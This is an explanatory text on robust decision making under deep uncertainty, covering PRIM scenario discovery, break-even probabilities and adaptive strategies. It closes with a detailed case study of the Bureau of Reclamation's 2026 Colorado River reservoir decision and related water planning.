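Small samples produce unstable boxes even when there are no other problems, as the low overlap figures for standard PRIM show. They also make a box look better than it is. If a box holds 20 futures and all of them fail, the true failure rate inside it could still be as low as 86 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence, and lower still because PRIM selected the box for its high failure rate. Arzamasov and Böhm showed with another box-finding algorithm that scoring boxes on the data that produced them can even reverse the ranking of two methods. The best remedy is to run the model on new futures sampled inside the box.

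A box can still be right if its limits move with the threshold. In Alder Valley, the smallest box that holds every shortage above 10 million cubic metres covers demand growth of at least 17.5 percent combined with any fall in rainfall. At a threshold of 5 million, it covers growth of at least about 11 percent and rainfall up to 8 percent above normal. At 15 million, it covers growth of at least about 24 percent and rainfall at least 8 percent below normal. Demand growth and rainfall both matter each time, so the agency can trust the explanation but should treat the limits as approximate. If rainfall had dropped out of the box at 15 million, the explanation would be in doubt.

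Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation‐based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, note that analysts commonly apply a threshold to the last value of a result that changes over time. If a plan left a town short of water throughout the 2040s but supply recovered by 2050, the plan would count as a success. They instead group runs whose results follow similar paths over time, and then search for the conditions behind each group.

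Correlated inputs can make a box misleading in two ways. If the analysts sampled rainfall and imports so that they fall together, PRIM may restrict rainfall when the real cause is the loss of imports. If they sampled the two independently although a regional drought would reduce both, the box may contain very unlikely combinations, such as a severe drought in which every contracted import arrives.

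The input ranges analysts choose can also change the result, especially with algorithms that return a single box. In Arzamasov and Böhm's one-input example, failure is certain below 1, happens about half the time between 1 and 2, and never happens above 2. An algorithm that scores boxes on a common measure combining size and purity picks the box from 0 to 1 if the analysts' range ends below 3, and the box from 0 to 2 if it ends above 3. PRIM's path contains both boxes in both cases, and each appears as a bend in the curve.

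### A dense box can still be wrong

Density measures how well a box fits the model's runs. Suppose Alder Valley adopts its narrowest box (demand growth above 28.75 percent, rainfall down by more than 15 percent), which has a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 50 percent in the agency's model. Suppose also that the geologist is right about the wells that run dry once rainfall has dropped by 20 percent. Every future in the box still fails, so its density stays at 100 percent. But the plan now fails in 30 percent of all futures instead of 21, and because all the new failures lie outside the box, coverage drops to 35 percent.

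The agency could not have discovered this from the original runs, even with resampling or a significance test, because both reuse those runs. It would have had to keep the box fixed, run the geologist's version of the model and count the failures again.

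## Comparing strategies and redesigning them

Once analysts have found the scenario in which a strategy fails, the parties only have to consider how likely that scenario is, and they do not have to agree on the likelihood. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running risk analysis backwards, by asking what people would have to believe to choose one option over another.

### How likely would the scenario have to be?

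Suppose strategy X does better outside the scenario and strategy Y does better inside it. Let g be X's average advantage outside the scenario, h be Y's average advantage inside it, and p be the probability of the scenario. X is then ahead by (1 − p)g − ph on average. The lead disappears at the break-even probability:

p* = g / (g + h)

X has the higher expected value below p*, and Y has it above.

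For example, if the scenario is the fourth future in the earlier table, plan A is worth 0 in the scenario, plan B 6 and plan C 3. Across the other three futures, weighted equally, A averages 10, B 6 and C 8.67.

| Choice | g | h | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 10 − 8.67 = 1.33 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0.31 |
| A or B | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0.40 |
| C or B | 8.67 − 6 = 2.67 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.47 |

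Plan A is best if the scenario's probability is below 0.31, C if it is between 0.31 and 0.47, and B if it is higher. Without C, the threshold between A and B would be 0.40, so a councillor who put the probability at 0.35 would choose A and one who put it at 0.45 would choose B. With C available, both prefer C and don't need to agree on the probability. This is the main reason to keep designing new strategies after the first comparison.

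The break-even figures still depend on how analysts weight the futures outside the scenario. If all that weight went to future 1, C would be best between 0.25 and 0.50. If it all went to future 3, where C is worth only 8, C would never beat both of the others. The thresholds are worth recalculating under a few different weightings before anyone relies on them.

In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) first asked under what conditions hardening the Port of Los Angeles against extreme floods would pay for itself, and then whether those conditions were likely enough to justify the expense. Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) explain in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise* that this order lets analysts present well-established and disputed evidence separately. The port's managers can then decide how much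 weight to give each.

### From a vulnerability to an adaptive strategy

Planners can also use a scenario to improve the strategy. In the version of Alder Valley's problem where 80 percent of imports arrive, the recycling plan fails when extra demand and lost local supply together exceed 32 million cubic metres. The agency can respond with shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts, which are part of robust decision making and come from Assumption-Based Planning.

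Rebates for water-saving appliances would be a shaping action. They would make the scenario less likely by slowing the growth in demand, although the agency can't change the rainfall. As a hedge, the agency might buy land and permits for new wells without drilling them yet. If a hedge costs c in every future and avoids a loss of L in the scenario, then g is c, h is L − c, and the break-even probability is c/L. Permits that cost $2 million and would save $40 million on emergency supplies are worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of the scenario above 5 percent.

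A signpost needs a quantity to watch and a trigger, the value at which the agency acts. The obvious quantity is the sum of extra demand and lost supply, but a trigger of 32 million would be too late. If the wells take eight years to build and the sum rises by 1.5 million a year, the agency has to start at 32 − 8 × 1.5, or 20 million. A single dry year could also push the sum past 20 million, so the agency would probably watch a ten-year average. The average of a steadily rising quantity lags about four and a half years behind it, so if the agency kept the trigger at 20 million, it would finish the wells more than four years late. To correct for the lag, it would have to lower the trigger to about 13 million.

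Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) argue in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* that accounts of robust decision making explain how to find vulnerabilities much better than how to set triggers. They borrow a rule of thumb from earlier work on adaptive policies. If an uncertain input appears in every failure scenario, planners should address it now with a fixed measure, but if it appears in only one, they can wait and monitor it with a signpost.

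### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

RAND's early study of climate policy went through all of these steps, although it predates the use of PRIM for scenario discovery. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as taxing carbon. In standard economic theory, a tax is enough unless markets fail. One such failure is that nobody pays early buyers of a new technology for bringing down its price and showing later buyers how well it works. People disagreed about how large these benefits to later buyers were.

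The model simulated a population of energy users choosing among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. The users differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much risk they would accept, and they learned about a new technology by asking a sample of other users. Costs fell with use, to C₀N^(−β) after N adoptions, where C₀ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of adoptions therefore multiplied the cost by 2^(−β), a 13 percent fall when β is 0.2. The model had more than 40 parameters, about 30 of them uncertain.

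Counting the option of doing nothing, there were four strategies: no policy, a tax, a subsidy, and the two combined. The policies were adaptive from the start:

- The tax began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy shrank.
- The subsidy covered 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended for good if the technology's market share passed 50 percent, or if the share was still below 20 percent after 15 years.

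The study used a search algorithm to produce 1,611 futures in which the model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. The match to 1995 was loose, since the simulated share of high-emission technologies in that year ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 70 percent.

In a regression on the 1,611 futures, four inputs then best predicted whether low-emission technology would hold more than a fifth of the market in 2045: how fast costs fell with use, how much users learned from one another, how averse they were to risk, and how much their preferences varied. Robalino and Lempert added the damage from climate change as a fifth. They ran the strategies over a grid of these five inputs, holding the other inputs at their averages, and measured regret in terms of world economic output from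 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best where users were similar, learned little from one another and saw costs fall only slightly. Elsewhere the combination did better, and the subsidy alone was never a good choice. The combination also compared better with the tax when users' risk aversion was either very low or very high. Users with low risk aversion adopt the technology anyway, so a subsidy speeds up adoption at little cost. Among very cautious users, a few bad early experiences can delay adoption for years, and a subsidy can get it started despite those experiences.

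Robalino and Lempert then found that a policymaker should prefer the combination if the probability of important side benefits was above about one in three. By the break-even formula, the combination therefore gained roughly twice as much where the side benefits were important as it lost where they were not.

A threshold like this helps only people who can form a view about the scenario, which was difficult here. Robalino and Lempert could compare the fall in costs with real data, and they found that a β of 0.1, a sixth of the estimate for natural gas turbines, was enough to justify a subsidy if users were varied and cautious. But they had no data on how fast users learn from one another, and they wrote that their model of learning almost certainly represented real networks poorly. A policymaker could therefore accept the threshold of one in three without knowing whether the real economy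 was above or below it.

The last step was to look for counter-examples. A search algorithm examined roughly 5,000 futures across the full range of every input, looking for any in which the tax alone beat the combination. Apart from the cases already known, it found three kinds:

- Users learned nothing from one another.
- They learned a little but all had the same preferences.
- Energy costs had no effect on economic growth.

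The first two fit the earlier explanation. The third was new, and the grid could not have revealed it because the grid held that input at its average. The third also makes sense, since a carbon tax that raises energy prices without slowing growth does little economic harm. In some other futures, chance made the results vary so much that Robalino and Lempert could not tell which strategy was better.

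The analyses above relied on one model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision making to several climate-economy models with different structures, without assigning them probabilities. As its title indicates, a policy that has to perform well across the models cuts emissions faster.

### Letting an algorithm propose the strategies

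Robalino and Lempert chose their tax and subsidy by finding the best version of each in a single average future. Analysts can also design candidate strategies by hand, but this becomes difficult when a strategy has many settings and several conflicting goals. Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. The algorithm starts with random strategies, tests them in the model, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. It returns a Pareto set, a group of strategies that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Analysts then test these strategies over the whole ensemble and look for their vulnerabilities as usual.

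MORDM searches for strategies using only one reference future, so the strategies it finds may do badly in others. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares MORDM with two alternatives. Multi-scenario MORDM repeats the search in several futures where the first candidates failed. Many-objective robust optimisation scores every candidate over a set of futures during the search.

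Plans A, B and C show why this matters even when utility is the only goal. A search in future 1 would return only A, and a second search in future 4 would add B. Neither would find C, because it is not the best plan in any single future. Yet C is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of future 4 between 0.31 and 0.47. A search that scored each plan on both its average and its worst result over all four futures would keep all three.

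Bartholomew and Kwakkel ran the three methods on the textbook lake problem. The more a method took robustness into account during the search, the more robust its strategies were when tested on a large ensemble, and the worse they did in the individual reference futures. This loss is known as the price of robustness. Strategies that adapted to the state of the lake were more robust than fixed schedules but did not reduce this loss. Bartholomew and Kwakkel favour multi-scenario MORDM as a practical compromise because it needs a reasonable amount of computing. However, a slow model might allow only one search.

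An algorithm can also design the later decisions along with the first one. In *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) look for one initial decision that suits every future, plus a contingency decision for each way events could unfold, without assigning probabilities to any of them. The number of branches makes this difficult. Five possible developments at each of three points in time produce 125 paths, and three goals per path produce 375 results to balance. Shavazipour and Stewart therefore also propose planning only one step ahead and planning again once that step is over.

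### Adaptive policy pathways

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from the Netherlands, designs strategies around timing. Planners work out each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives, and use projections to estimate when those conditions might arrive. They then link measures into sequences, so that a new one takes over when the last is no longer sufficient. The sequences are drawn like a metro map, where each line is a measure and each station is a point where planners can or must switch to another. The map also shows which later options a first step would rule out.

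Kwakkel and colleagues applied robust decision making and the pathways method to the Waas, the hypothetical Dutch river. Their robust decision making analysis tested 14 policies in 5,000 futures each, or 70,000 runs. It went through three rounds of scenario discovery:

| Round | Policies examined | Counted as a failure | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | Flood damage above €50 billion | 0.91 | 0.90 |
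| 2 | Higher dikes; more room for the river | Flood damage above €10 billion | 0.35 and 0.29 (two boxes) | 0.61 and 0.48 |
| 3 | Three stronger versions of the dike plan | More than 300 deaths | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The first scenario, severe climate change combined with urban growth, was clear. The later ones were much less clear because the new measures had dealt with the obvious failures and the remaining failures were more scattered. The scenarios still pointed to a useful signpost, the 30-year average of the number of days with very low river flow. The final strategy builds dikes for a flood expected once in 500 years, and raises them to a once-in-1,000-years standard if this average indicates severe climate change. This adaptive strategy reduced costs, damage and deaths further.

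For the pathways method, an evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 sequences of measures in 200 futures each, or 200,000 runs, and returned 11 pathways. The map of these pathways shows that slightly higher dikes would be enough for 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, while a small or medium-sized scheme to give the river more room would be enough for only a few years. The algorithm could move to the next measure only after a flood of a given size in the previous five years, so the pathways respond to floods that have already happened. It could not have found the low-flow signpost because that was not on the list of possible rules.

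Scenario discovery works well with pathway mapping. It can supply the map's signposts, and analysts can test finished pathways over a large ensemble of futures to find where they fail.

### When to stop, and whether the start decides the end

Each new strategy has its own vulnerabilities, so an opponent can always ask for another round of testing and redesign. The parties can stop at a strategy they are willing to adopt, but the break-even probability gives them a more definite test. If the next improvement costs $3 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million in the remaining scenario, it is worth paying for only if that scenario is at least 3 percent likely. The parties have a good reason to stop if none of them thinks it is that likely, and if one of them does, they at least know which scenario the next round would address.

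The more serious objection is path dependence, which means that the starting point and the choices made along the way can determine the result. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded from the Waas case that the process is "path-dependent and open ended", and their own analysis illustrates this. After the second round, they kept improving the dike plan but considered giving the river more room only as an addition to higher dikes. They also started with a looser definition of failure and tightened it after the first round, mainly because the stricter one would have given PRIM too many overlapping boxes at the start. Another team could reasonably have made different choices and recommended a different plan. Raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard was the only solution that both methods examined or produced.

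Robust decision making did not reach a bad answer in this case. When Kwakkel and colleagues scored its final strategy on the same measures as the 11 pathways, no pathway beat it on every measure. The broader search also depended on how it was first framed, as the missing low-flow rule shows. But these results come from one hypothetical river, and nobody has yet established when analyses with different starting points will reach the same strategy.

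An agency can check for path dependence by running the loop twice, starting from different plans. Alder Valley could have one team begin with the recycling plant and another with the larger reservoir, and let each add any measure on the shared list. If both teams choose similar near-term actions, the starting point probably did not matter much. Otherwise, the agency can test both strategies against the same ensemble and calculate how likely the scenario that separates them would have to be to change which one is preferred.

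## The Colorado River, from the 2012 study to the 2026 decision

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. The Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) take their water mostly above Powell, and the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) take theirs below it. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates both dams, has used robust decision making and related methods on the river since 2012, the method's longest-running application.

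Planners measure the river's supply by its natural flow at Lees Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam. This is the water that would pass if nobody upstream had stored or used any. The usual unit is a million acre-feet (maf), about 1.2 cubic kilometres. The law allots 7.5 maf a year to each basin and 1.5 maf to Mexico, or 16.5 maf in all. Natural flow averaged 14.6 maf from 1906 to 2024, and only 12.4 maf from 2000 to 2024.

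### The 2012 Basin Study

The Bureau and the seven states carried out the Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study to find out whether the river could meet demand through 2060. RAND joined them in 2012, and *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's part. The study used more than 23,000 futures. Each combined a flow sequence from one of four sources (the historical record, reconstructions of the distant past, a blend of the two, and climate models) with one of six projections of demand and one of two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026.

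The analysts then searched for the conditions in which existing plans failed, and defined failure separately for each basin. Plans failed in the Upper Basin if less than 75 maf passed Lee Ferry, the legal boundary between the basins, in any ten-year period. This threshold comes from the 1922 compact that divided the river. Plans failed in the Lower Basin if Lake Mead dropped below 1,000 feet above sea level.

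| Failure | Long-term average flow | Driest eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Basin falls short at Lee Ferry | Below 13.8 maf a year | Below 11.2 maf a year |
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Below 15 maf a year | Below 13 maf a year |

Each scenario required both of its conditions to hold. The Lower Basin's scenario required no change in climate beyond what the record already contained, whereas the Upper Basin's required a river drier than its long-run history. The river has since moved well into the Lower Basin's scenario. Its flow averaged about 12.4 maf a year from 2017 to 2024, the same as the average since 2000. The Bureau and the states have repeatedly taken emergency measures, so reservoir levels are not a clean test of the 2012 result.

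The study's participants had proposed more than 150 ways to save or add water, and the team built four portfolios from them. The first favoured reliable technology and the second favoured the environment. The third contained only the measures those two shared, and the fourth contained every measure in either. Conservation in cities and on farms was an early step in all four. The simulations added a portfolio's measures only when signposts, such as falling reservoirs, showed they were needed. Every portfolio reduced the number of failures, but none eliminated them. The study did not recommend one portfolio over the others or commit anyone to a cut.

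### Why the Bureau stopped estimating risk

The rules for running the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026. To replace them, the Bureau had to prepare an environmental impact statement, a legally required comparison of the options. The Bureau began work on the statement in June 2023 and published a draft in January 2026.

In earlier planning, the Bureau of Reclamation reported risk as the percentage of simulated flow sequences in which a reservoir fell below a critical level. An appendix to the draft, the Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), explains why the agency stopped doing this. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes robust decision making.) The percentage depends heavily on which sequences go into the model, and scientists do not agree on how likely each one is. If the chosen sequences are too wet, decision-makers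 stop preparing for plausible outcomes, and if they are too dry, people face unnecessary cuts.

The final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), is more direct. The Bureau writes that its earlier risk projections failed to show how much danger the reservoirs were in, and that this was one reason the system was poorly protected when the drought continued. Its investments in better forecasts since 2004 had also brought only limited improvement.

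Few agencies admit so plainly that their forecasts misled them. A different method might still not have produced stricter rules in 2007, because such rules would have required the states to accept larger cuts.

### Four hundred flows and three starting points

The draft used 400 flow sequences from five collections. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how it chose them.

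| Collection | What it represents | Sequences used |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | The flows of 1988 to 2023, replayed from different starting years | All 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate model projections under two emissions pathways | All 64 |
| Drying with Variability | A continuing decline, with larger swings between wet and dry | All 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | A drought from 1576 to 1600, with its years reshuffled | 50 of 100 |
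| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Older climate projections, arranged in the wet and dry order of the distant past | 150 of 5,600 |

The Bureau kept the first three collections whole for continuity with earlier studies, then used the other two to fill gaps. The Kennard-Stone algorithm compared sequences on 13 statistics, such as the average flow in the driest ten years. It repeatedly added the sequence that differed most from all those already chosen, until the set was full.

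Before drawing from the largest collection, the Bureau removed 996 very wet sequences because it considered flows that high dubious. It describes no similar filter for very dry sequences. About half of the final 400 sequences average less than 13.0 maf a year, the average from 1988 to 2024, and about a tenth average less than 11. A planner might well want a set that leans dry for this river, but using one lowers every score based on how many futures an option succeeds in.

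The draft paired each sequence with three possible reservoir levels for the end of 2026, which gave 1,200 futures (400 × 3) for each option. The levels came from projections made in November 2024, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Initial Conditions* (2026).

| Starting point | Lake Powell | Lake Mead |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,511 feet | 1,038 feet |
| Middle | 3,574 feet | 1,063 feet |
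| High | 3,629 feet | 1,079 feet |

The year 2025 was dry, and by November the projections for Powell at the end of 2026 ranged from 3,490 to 3,615 feet. The third of the draft's futures that used the high case therefore started with Powell about 14 feet above the top of that range. The Bureau kept them, arguing that its vulnerability results depend less on the starting point than a risk estimate would. The final statement reports 400 futures instead of 1,200, which suggests that it uses one starting point for each sequence.

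An outside reviewer also checked the river model and found nothing that would invalidate the results, but identified several problems to fix before the final statement, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Batch Peer Review for Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS) Modeling*.

### From a performance goal to a flow threshold

The Bureau scored each option's robustness with the domain criterion, which is the percentage of futures in which the option meets a performance goal. Each goal has four parts: a quantity, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. For example, one goal is to keep Lake Powell's monthly level above 3,500 feet in 100 percent of months, so a future with even one month at 3,499 feet counts as a failure.

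The Bureau tested Powell at 3,500 feet and Mead at 975 to leave a margin above the levels at which their dams can no longer generate power. For Glen Canyon Dam that level is 3,490 feet, below which it also may not be able to release water reliably to the states downstream. For Hoover Dam it is 950 feet. Specialists from several agencies helped set goals for other subjects, including fish and air quality. The draft contains more than 100 such analyses across 17 subjects.

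For vulnerability, the Bureau used PRIM in an unusually simple form. It tested 15 statistics of the river's flow one at a time, so each "box" was just a cut-off on a single statistic. The procedure in the draft went as follows:

1. For each statistic and each option, find the cut-off at which about 90 percent of the futures predicted to succeed do succeed.
2. Compare the statistics by how accurately they predict failure, averaged over the options.
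3. Report the cut-offs for the best statistic.

If 500 futures lie on the wet side of a cut-off, about 450 of them should meet the goal. The rule limits failures on the wet side but does not guarantee that most futures on the dry side fail.

According to the draft, the Supply Driven option is likely to let Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river has a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 maf. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf. A water manager can compare these two numbers without accepting any estimate of how probable such a drought is.

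This simple description can miss some failures because a ten-year average does not show when the dry years come. If Powell starts at 3,511 feet, two dry years at the beginning could push it below 3,500, even if the next eight are wet enough to bring the average back up. A second condition, on the starting level or the first few years' flow, would have made the description longer but might have caught these failures.

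The Bureau also tried to make the method usable for others. It ran six training webinars in 2023 and published a web tool in which anyone could design reservoir rules and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025 the tool had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The tool played a major part in designing Maximum Operational Flexibility, one of the options in the draft. That option started from a proposal by conservation groups.

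### Where each option breaks

The draft compared five options, and the final statement added a sixth, the Preferred Alternative. Shortage here means a planned cut in deliveries from Lake Mead, including assumed cuts for Mexico. The robustness scores cover 2027 to 2039. The last two columns give thresholds for the average flow from 2027 to 2036. The Bureau considers an option vulnerable if the average flow is at or below its threshold.

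| Option | Largest planned shortage (maf a year) | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 feet | Futures with Mead always above 975 feet | Flow threshold for Powell (maf) | Flow threshold for Mead (maf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 | 14.5 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 | 11.1 |
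| Supply Driven, cuts shared in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 | 10.0 |

No Action, which returns to the rules in force before 2007, fails under almost all conditions. Every ten-year period since 1906 had an average flow below the No Action threshold for Powell. Nine periods were below the threshold for the Supply Driven option, and seven of those have ended since 2000. No ten-year period on record has been dry enough to reach the thresholds for the Preferred Alternative.

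Every option that keeps Powell high releases less water downstream, cuts deliveries more, or both. The Supply Driven option ties Powell's releases mainly to the river's natural flow over the previous three years. It does poorly at Powell but has the best score at Mead when users share cuts in proportion to their entitlements. Sharing the cuts by legal priority lowers that score by 12 points. The Bureau attributes the difference to how each way of sharing affects the water that users conserve and store in the lake.

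The flow thresholds should be treated more cautiously than the Bureau treats them. It describes the Preferred Alternative as "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" over the next ten years, because the river has never averaged as little as 10.1 maf for a decade. Yet Powell falls below 3,500 feet at some point before 2040 in 42 percent of the modelled futures. If the draft's 90 percent rule applied and both figures covered the same years, flow would have to average 10.1 maf or less in at least 36 percent of the futures. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of the 400 sequences, only about a tenth of which average below 11 maf over the full period to 2060.

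Some of the gap may come from the three extra years in the robustness score, and short periods vary more than long ones. The final analysis may also have used a different accuracy rule. But many of the failures probably occur at flows above the threshold. In PRIM's terms, the condition would then have high density and low coverage, meaning that a decade that dry would very likely bring failure but a wetter one would not guarantee success. Anyone relying on the threshold would need to know both its density and its coverage.

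The Bureau estimates that 2017 to 2026 will become the driest ten years on record, averaging about 11.5 maf a year. A repeat of that decade would be dry enough to bring Powell below 3,500 feet under Supply Driven and Basic Coordination, but it would still be 1.4 maf a year wetter than the Preferred Alternative's threshold.

### The driest futures

The Bureau's results support the criticism that none of the options cuts deeply enough for the driest futures. In its "critically dry" category, the river averages less than 10 maf a year from 2027 to 2036. Under those conditions, Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 87 percent of months, Enhanced Coordination in 72 percent and the Preferred Alternative in 62 percent. Lake Mead does worse under the same three options and is below 975 feet in 49 to 59 percent of months.

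Full deliveries to the Lower Basin and Mexico take 9.0 maf a year, and evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead take about another 1.3. The largest planned shortage, 4.0 maf, would reduce that total from 10.3 to 6.3. Flows in the critically dry futures range from about 6.8 to just under 10 maf a year. That would leave the four Upper Basin states between 0.5 and 3.7 maf for all their own uses and losses, before counting the tributaries that join below Lees Ferry. In the driest of these futures, the largest planned shortage would not balance the river unless the Upper Basin also gave up most of its water.

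None of the options includes a cut of that kind. The Preferred Alternative allows for voluntary Upper Basin contributions of up to 0.2 maf a year, and the largest amount in any option is 0.35 maf, starting in the eleventh year. The omission reflects a legal and political dispute over whether the Upper Basin can be required to make cuts at all.

The Bureau accepts that even unprecedented reductions may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. This finding is useful, but analysts would normally go on to redesign the options. After the draft, the *Conservation Groups’ Joint Comment Letter* asked for something similar, urging the Bureau to build a new framework from the elements that the analysis showed to work instead of choosing one of the existing options. It also called for incentives to reduce total water use as supplies decline, arguing that reallocating scarcity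 would not stabilise the reservoirs.

### The decision of August 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation had hoped that the states would agree on a plan of their own, and its *Description of Alternatives* (2026) recounts how they failed to do so. The Upper and Lower Basin states submitted rival proposals in 2024. After preliminary modelling, the Bureau concluded that neither was an adequate basis for running the two reservoirs together. In the spring and summer of 2025, all seven states considered the idea behind the Supply Driven option but did not fully agree on it. By the time the public could comment on the draft, the talks had moved on to other ideas.

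According to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the Bureau of Reclamation received 18,127 submissions on the draft, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. The Bureau published the final statement on July 31, 2026, and its parent department, the Department of the Interior, adopted the Preferred Alternative on August 21.

The decision creates a ten-year framework, to 2036, within which the department will normally issue new reservoir rules every two years. The original plan was to fix the rules for about 20 years, but the Bureau judged that unwise without an agreement among the states. The framework permits Lower Basin shortages of up to 3.0 maf a year and annual releases from Powell of 5 to 12 maf. If the states reach an agreement, the department will give it priority.

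The framework resembles an adaptive strategy, with near-term rules and levels to watch, but it largely lacks corrective actions agreed in advance. When the Bureau expects Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Mead below 1,000, the framework calls for consultation about further action, which leaves much of that action to be negotiated when the reservoirs are already close to failing. In the Inland Empire agency's plan, by contrast, a supply gap above a set threshold triggered corrective action.

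The open design also weakens the link between the analysis and the decision. The Bureau could not simulate unwritten rules, so it modelled one plausible version, with shortages of up to 3.6 maf including Mexico's share. *Interior sets 1.25M-acre-foot Colorado River cut for Lower Basin* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the rules for 2027 and 2028 cut 1.25 maf a year from Arizona, California and Nevada and require nothing of the Upper Basin. The modelled version allows deeper cuts in those two years if Lake Mead nears a critical level. Even so, the scores of 58 and 72 percent are based on the assumption that future officials will impose very large shortages.

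Officials were under pressure from low reservoirs when they made the decision. *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), which announced the new rules, reports that Lake Powell and Lake Mead had both reached record lows in the preceding weeks. Their combined contents were the smallest since Powell began to fill in 1963.

### Who takes the cuts

Reactions to the final statement split by basin. Cohen and Fernandez's *Utah is ‘encouraged’ while Arizona sees the feds’ Colorado River plan* (2026) reports that Utah called itself "encouraged" and Arizona called the plan "draconian". ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reports that Arizona's cut rises by 48 percent to 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 percent of its supply from the river. That cut is about three-fifths of the total reduction. Von Kaenel (2026), in *Feds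 impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows*, wrote that the government had broken the deadlock by putting the immediate burden on the Lower Basin, which could lead to a legal fight between the states.

The analysis settled some points without requiring the states to agree on a forecast. Utah and Arizona can look at the same table and see that Basic Coordination fails at Powell in a decade like the last one, and that Maximum Operational Flexibility probably does not. The states could not have settled these points with a single risk percentage, since each side could have blamed an unwelcome number on the choice of flows.

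But the table cannot show who should give up the water. A break-even probability helps a town choose between two plans because the town that chooses also bears the loss if it chooses wrong. On the Colorado, a deep Lower Basin cut reduces Arizona's water supply in every year it applies, while much of the benefit of a fuller Lake Powell goes to other states, so Arizona and Utah could agree on the chance of a drought and still want opposite plans.

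Holding water back in Powell keeps the dam working but can take the ten-year flow past Lee Ferry below the compact's figure of 75 maf. In the critically dry futures, the median ten-year flow is 73.9 maf under the Preferred Alternative and 70.6 maf under Enhanced Coordination, which protects Powell better. It is 76.0 maf under Basic Coordination, which protects Powell much less. The states disagree about what the Upper Basin would owe if the flow fell below 75 maf, and running the model over more futures will not settle that legal question.

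The dispute has reached the courts. *Colorado River Insights, 2026*, published in December 2026 by the independent scholars of the Colorado River Research Group, describes a year of failed negotiations and new litigation. The group's chair, Doug Kenney, writes that bargaining between the states is giving way to decisions by judges. The current rules expire at the end of 2028. The Bureau's model assumes that from 2029 the Lower Basin will take its cuts in order of legal priority, unless the water users agree on another way to share them.

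## Other uses in water, flood and climate planning

On the Colorado River, seven states and a federal agency are bound by the same rules. In most other applications of robust decision making, a single utility, city or port controls the plan, so it can act on the findings without first settling which state should lose water. Even so, the results have varied widely. One utility found it could cut a quarter of its planned spending, while a flood study elsewhere may have changed nothing.

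### A review rule in the Inland Empire

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency was one of the first water suppliers to use the method. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. In 2007 RAND's analysts modelled the agency's supplies in WEAP, a widely used program for simulating water systems. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, and the analysts discussed the results with managers and local constituents in workshops.

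*Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010) calls adaptive strategies an obvious solution in principle. In practice, according to Lempert and colleagues, water managers had no way to make a plan flexible while keeping it rigorous and remaining accountable to the public. The analysts added a five-yearly review to the 2005 plan. Unlike a promise to adjust as needed, which is hard to check, the review was specific enough to simulate, so the agency could count the failures it prevented.

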